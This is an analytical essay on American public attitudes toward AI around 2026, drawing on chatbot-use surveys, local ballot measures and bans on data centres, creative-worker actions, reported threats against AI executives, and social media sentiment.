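Answering a poll takes little effort, and the experiments on AI users mostly involved imaginary situations or small sums of money. People's behaviour outside polls and experiments is a different kind of evidence, and it is mixed. More Americans use chatbots each year, but in 2026 they repeatedly voted against the data centres that run them.

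### Who uses chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from about a third in the summer of 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About a quarter used one every day.

Pew changed its question between the two surveys, so the rise may be a little larger than it looks. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and it asked only those who had heard at least a little about them, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*. The later survey asked whether people ever use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have answered yes in 2024 but might answer no to the later question.

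According to Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer questions of public interest, the spread of AI is years ahead of the early spread of the personal computer and the internet. This fits survey results, in which 54% of American adults were online about five years after the internet reached the public, while chatbots reached almost the same share in a little over three years. But ChatGPT was free and ran on equipment people already owned, so fast adoption is weak evidence of enthusiasm.

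Estimates also depend on what counts as use. Economics Observatory cites a survey backed by the Federal Reserve in which 55% of US adults used AI tools. It also cites Microsoft figures of under 30% for Denmark, about 35% for Britain and over 60% for Singapore.

Use and concern did not grow at the same time. By the summer of 2023, 52% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, but only 18% had used ChatGPT. Since then, the share who have used ChatGPT has more than doubled, to 44%, and overall concern is back at its 2023 level. The table compares age groups, using ChatGPT figures from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* and concern figures from Pew's separate series.

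| Age | Use ChatGPT, 2024 | Use ChatGPT, 2026 | More concerned, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 43% | 61% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 27% | 55% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 17% | 37% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 6% | 19% | 59% | 59% |

ChatGPT use rose by at least 13 points in every age group, but concern rose sharply among the youngest, fell among people aged 50 to 64 and did not change among the oldest. If using ChatGPT reliably made people more concerned, or reliably made them less concerned, concern should have moved in the same direction in every group. These are group averages, so they can't show how concern changed among the people who started using ChatGPT.

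In the February survey, 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots and 33% expected AI to be bad for society, while 41% of lower-income adults used them and 40% expected AI to be bad for society. Adults under 30 also used chatbots at a rate of 66%, but 48% expected AI to harm society. Young and upper-income adults may have the same experience of chatbots but very different job prospects.

### Using AI and disliking it

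In Gallup's surveys, users like AI more than non-users do, but many users are critical of it. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and at least 61% think AI is advancing too quickly. Even if every non-user in that age group held that view, at least 27% of the group must both use chatbots and hold it. The true figure is probably much higher.

One reason is that people can find a tool useful and still fear its wider effects. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Asked about society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive impact and 40% a negative one.

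AI also reaches people who did not ask for it. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Since only 49% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. They are in a similar position to the British shoppers of the late 1990s who could not easily avoid genetically modified soya, although search summaries are easier to recognise and skip.

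Pressure at work may be another reason. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but it did not ask how many had a choice. A copywriter whose rivals produce twice as much with AI may feel obliged to use it while wishing that nobody did. In that case, having to use it would be one reason she dislikes it. Pressure can also reduce use, as in the experiment where workers relied on AI less when a manager could see their use of it.

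Among the half of Americans who don't use chatbots, six in ten told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next among the five reasons Pew offered. Fewer than a third said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason, and fewer than one in five said the same about fear of what others would think. The list did not include moral objections, the environment or job losses, so the survey can't show how many people stay away for those reasons.

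About 40% of non-users, or about a fifth of all adults, said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next year. Firm refusers are at most that fifth in this survey, and many of the group may simply be uninterested. But 64% of respondents told Gallup in 2025 that they planned to resist AI in their own lives for as long as possible. Surveys of use count reluctant users the same as enthusiasts.

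### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one.

The measures varied considerably in force. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of them in Ohio, where four towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. One Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

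The data-centre industry lost 40 of 41 town votes, but that count does not show how close each vote was. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data-centre development, so almost a quarter sided with the industry. The result was still much clearer than that of Austria's nuclear referendum, which was decided by a single percentage point.

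The towns were not a random sample, because residents had proposed more than half of the measures. Places with an organised opposition were more likely to hold a vote, which should make the results more hostile than opinion in the country as a whole, but the difference seems small. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from July in which 70% of voters opposed data centres and 30% supported them. In another poll, by the energy news site Heatmap, 75% of Americans opposed a data centre nearby.

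Opposition on that scale needs votes from both parties. The results don't record how each party's supporters voted, but in an evenly divided town where every Democrat voted against a data centre, 27 of every 50 Republicans would have to do the same for the total to reach 77%. In Heatmap's polling, Republicans were the least opposed group, but opponents had come to outnumber supporters among them too.

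Politicians in both parties responded. Alexander, citing an analysis in *The New York Times*, mentions Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan who backed a one-year halt to data centre construction. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, who had welcomed Amazon's data centres a year earlier, ran a television advertisement calling his Republican opponent the "number one fan of data centers", and she attacked him over data centres in turn. A Democratic pollster told the newspaper that the movement had grown from the bottom up, with politicians following.

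The parties still took different positions. By late August, opposition to data centres had led President Trump to defend the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won his seat. In Texas, the Democrats elected as senator and governor had campaigned for a halt to building data centres and against a tax exemption for them, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

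Those victories are poor evidence of opinion on data centres, because people choose a senator for many reasons. After critics of data centres did well in an earlier round of elections, Fortune (2025) pointed out that no exit polls showed whether voters had been thinking about the issue. A ballot measure is much better evidence because voters decide only one issue.

### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state's environmental department from issuing certain permits to any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more, but it does not ban construction outright. According to the law firm Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), the pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study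 to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

New York's legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, and the governor chose to act separately (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

New York has almost no data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*), so a pause was easier there than it would have been in Ohio, which has more than 200 in operation. But developers' requests waiting for a connection to New York's grid in May totalled nearly 12 gigawatts, according to another law firm's note, Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. That is equivalent to about 240 data centres at the order's 50-megawatt threshold. Developers don't build everything they request, so the order must have delayed fewer than that.

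Local restrictions are more common. More than 500 towns restrict data centre building, according to a headline from Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. Axios reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 as communities resisted. Developers may also cancel for lack of money or electricity, so these cancellations can't all be attributed to local opposition.

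### Are these votes about AI?

Most opponents of data centres give reasons that have little to do with AI. When Fox News asked opponents for their reasons, energy and water ranked first, and dislike of AI ranked far lower. Trapnell lists similar worries, adding noise from cooling systems and the land the buildings take up. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up on almost every doorstep.

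Others object to who benefits and who is harmed. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. Mahoney sees the votes as part of a longer struggle over pollution in Black neighbourhoods, including the campaign against a facility that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis. People could make similar complaints about a refinery or a warehouse.

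Supporters have local reasons too. In the Fox News poll, they mostly wanted data centres for the jobs, and only 11% mentioned progress or the future. So the two sides are arguing largely about the benefits and drawbacks of having a data centre nearby. Data centres run video streaming and social media as well as AI, and many opponents presumably use those services.

Still, people's opinion of AI probably affects how much inconvenience they will accept. Residents may put up with a hospital's demand for power because they want the hospital. New York's order exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, which suggests that lawmakers think a building's purpose matters. The demands of data centres can also affect people's opinion of AI. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, reading about AI's electricity use lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for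 humanity.

Texas could provide a test of whether people oppose data centres because of local grievances or because of AI itself. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, has ordered data centres to protect the grid, save water and keep their costs off household bills. If opposition there falls when companies comply, the votes were mostly about bills and water. If it stays the same, either Texans don't believe the companies or they object to AI itself. Either way, people can bargain over prices, water and taxes far more easily than over whether AI should do creative work.

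### Strikes, petitions and refusals

Creative workers have organised against generative AI for longer than most other groups. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their new contract allowed studios to use AI but stopped them from requiring writers to use it or treating AI-generated text as a writer's work. The outcome resembles the royalties that musicians won in the 1940s, in that workers gained some control over the technology without stopping its use.

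Since then, unions and artists have objected to particular products. In September 2025, a company presented a synthetic actress called Tilly Norwood at the Zurich Film Festival. Within two days the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA had declared her "not an actor", and the British union Equity also condemned her, according to *Dream machine*. In January 2026 the music site Bandcamp banned AI music, and almost 800 creators signed a declaration accusing AI companies of theft. Bandcamp's ban is the closest parallel to the supermarkets' withdrawal of modified food, since in both cases sellers removed a product without waiting for the law. But Bandcamp has a much smaller share of the music market than those supermarkets had of the food market, so listeners can easily find AI songs elsewhere.

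The same book compares two figures about creative workers. Adobe surveyed 16,000 creators in eight countries and found that 86% used generative AI in their work. In a British government consultation on AI and copyright, 88% of the 10,112 people and organisations who replied through its website wanted AI companies to license the works they use in every case. Only 3% backed the government's preferred plan, which would have let companies use works unless the owner opted out.

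Neither figure describes creators as a whole. Adobe sells AI tools and is likely to reach people who use its software. A consultation attracts people who feel strongly enough to fill in a long form, and they aren't chosen at random. But the two results don't conflict. An illustrator who uses an image generator to try out ideas may also want its maker to pay for the pictures it was trained on.

Boycotts are the hardest of these actions to count, because people who stop using a chatbot leave no public trace. Four in ten British adults say they limit their use, but mostly because of privacy concerns or habit. Chatbot use is also growing so quickly that a company can lose some users and still gain many more, whereas shoppers who refused GM food in 1999 could put pressure on a supermarket because they were its existing customers.

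Reliable attendance figures for marches are rare. People demonstrated against AI projects in Seattle in October 2026 and in Frederick, Maryland, earlier that year. Nobody seems to have compiled attendance figures over several years, so news reports can show that protests have spread to more places, but not how many Americans have taken part. Reporters are also more likely to cover a new kind of protest than later ones like it.

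### Threats and attacks

A few opponents of AI have turned to violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a man from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and officers found a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. He pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, *The Wall Street Journal*).

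In June, police were looking for a young woman who had telephoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and details of the suspect's mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). Until a court has decided the case, it is unsafe to assume that the attack was the work of a movement, or even that opposition to AI was its main cause.

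Other incidents stopped short of violence. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. He told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. The police made no arrest. In the same month, another man allegedly threatened online to harm the children of Anthropic's staff.

Anger over data centres has mostly fallen on local officials. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, described threats against officials and the arrest of residents at public meetings. A Tom's Hardware headline mentions gunfire and councils that have stopped taking public comments. A total that combined arrests and shootings would make the movement look more violent than it is, because a resident whom police remove for shouting past a time limit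 has not attacked anyone.

The number of attacks is almost useless as a measure of how many people oppose AI. About half of American adults, well over 100 million people, are more concerned than excited about AI, while the serious attacks that reporters have described would involve a handful. If public concern doubled, the number of people willing to throw a petrol bomb might not change at all. That number could also rise while concern fell, if the remaining opponents became more desperate. Nor does a small number of attacks show that few people sympathise with the attackers. Magistrates who counted the frames the Luddites broke still could not tell how many of the Luddites' neighbours approved.

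Some researchers think the industry's own language adds to the danger of violence, because people may become desperate when they hear that AI is both inevitable and disruptive (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). AI executives do speak this way, and Axios found that several compared AI with the inevitable rise of the internet. The argument is plausible, since people who believe that votes and laws can't change anything have less reason to rely on them. But hundreds of millions of people have heard the same message without attacking anyone, so the message can't explain much on its own. The November ballots may be a partial remedy, because they showed opponents that an ordinary vote can stop a project.

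Companies have also begun to monitor their critics. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes one such project. A company whose staff have received death threats has good reason to watch for more. But activists who have threatened nobody may still see the monitoring as hostile, and some may stop speaking openly.

Threats and attacks are the clearest evidence of personal hostility over AI, which surveys have hardly measured. The reported targets are executives and officials with the power to build or approve projects, and none of these reports describes people attacking their neighbours for using ChatGPT. This hostility is closer to the murder of the mill owner William Horsfall in 1812 than to the dislike between Republicans and Democrats.

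### What people post

Research on opinions of AI relies heavily on surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys, while 4.4% (about 11 studies) analysed social media posts. Only eight studies concerned art and design, the subject of some of the angriest arguments online.

For *AI as We Describe It* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected English-language news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about chatbots and health from December 2022 to December 2024. Each item had to contain a word for LLMs and a word connected with health. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant items, which reduced the set from 62,783 to 21,773.

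The material was positive overall and became more positive over the two years. TikTok and Reddit varied more in tone than the news did and paid little attention to risks. Where risks came up, they mostly involved wrong or misleading information. Over the same period, the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 13 points, so these posts would have been a bad guide to national opinion.

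The posts' subject probably explains much of the difference. Medical research was the only area where more Americans expected AI to do good than harm, so posts about health should be more positive than posts about jobs or art. People who describe asking a chatbot about their symptoms have also chosen to use one. The study ends before most of the protests against data centres, and its search terms would miss a post that complained about "AI art" without mentioning health.

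Other research that Zhou and colleagues cite found more hostility. In one study, TikTok users disliked AI-generated art, partly because they found the pictures unsettling and partly because they thought copying artists' work was wrong. Another found that online technology communities were especially polarised over AI. A third found that AI influencers' opinions differed from the general public's, so their followers may get a false impression of how other people feel.

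The way sites organise discussion can also make a disagreement look like two camps. Reddit has separate communities for supporters of AI art (DefendingAIArt) and opponents of AI (antiai), and a third, aiwars, where the two sides argue. People join the first two because they have already chosen a side, so nearly everyone there agrees, and people with mixed feelings have little reason to post. A researcher who compared those two communities would find extreme polarisation even if most people elsewhere had mixed views.

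Insults are also hard to interpret. Critics call AI pictures and text "slop" and use "clanker", a word for robots in *Star Wars*, as a mock slur against chatbots and machines. These words express contempt for a product, while "AI bro", for an enthusiast, and "Luddite", for a critic, are aimed at people and come closer to hostility between sides. But people also use all of them as jokes, so counting how often they appear doesn't show how often they are meant with hatred.

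### A loud minority?

Some people in the industry doubt that the backlash is large. Executives at several leading AI companies told Axios that they were surprised by the public's negative opinions, and the head of a firm that makes an AI email assistant said, "We don't really see that." Such a firm hears mainly from its customers, who are the least likely to dislike AI.

A small group can look like a large one online. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets from all American adults there. On a hypothetical site with 1,000 users, 70 of the 100 most active might be hostile to AI, along with 360 of the other 900. If the most active 100 write 80% of the posts, and hostile users post as much as others within each group, then 64% of posts come from hostile users, although only 43% of users are hostile. Pew's figure covers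 tweets on all subjects, and posts about AI might be more or less concentrated.

Probability surveys show that a loud minority can't fully explain the backlash. They count each person once, however often that person posts, and all five recent American surveys found more people negative than positive. Local ballots provide a similar check because each resident has one vote. In those ballots, 77% voted against the industry, although ballots count only people who turn out.

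People who dislike AI intensely and act on that dislike in ways other than voting are probably a minority. Only 17% of Americans told Ipsos that AI was extremely bad for society, and about a fifth rule out using a chatbot in the next year. Nobody has asked a random sample of Americans whether they have marched against AI, cancelled a subscription over it or blocked an account for promoting it. A survey that did so, and asked the same people how they use AI, could show how many of the protesters use chatbots at work.
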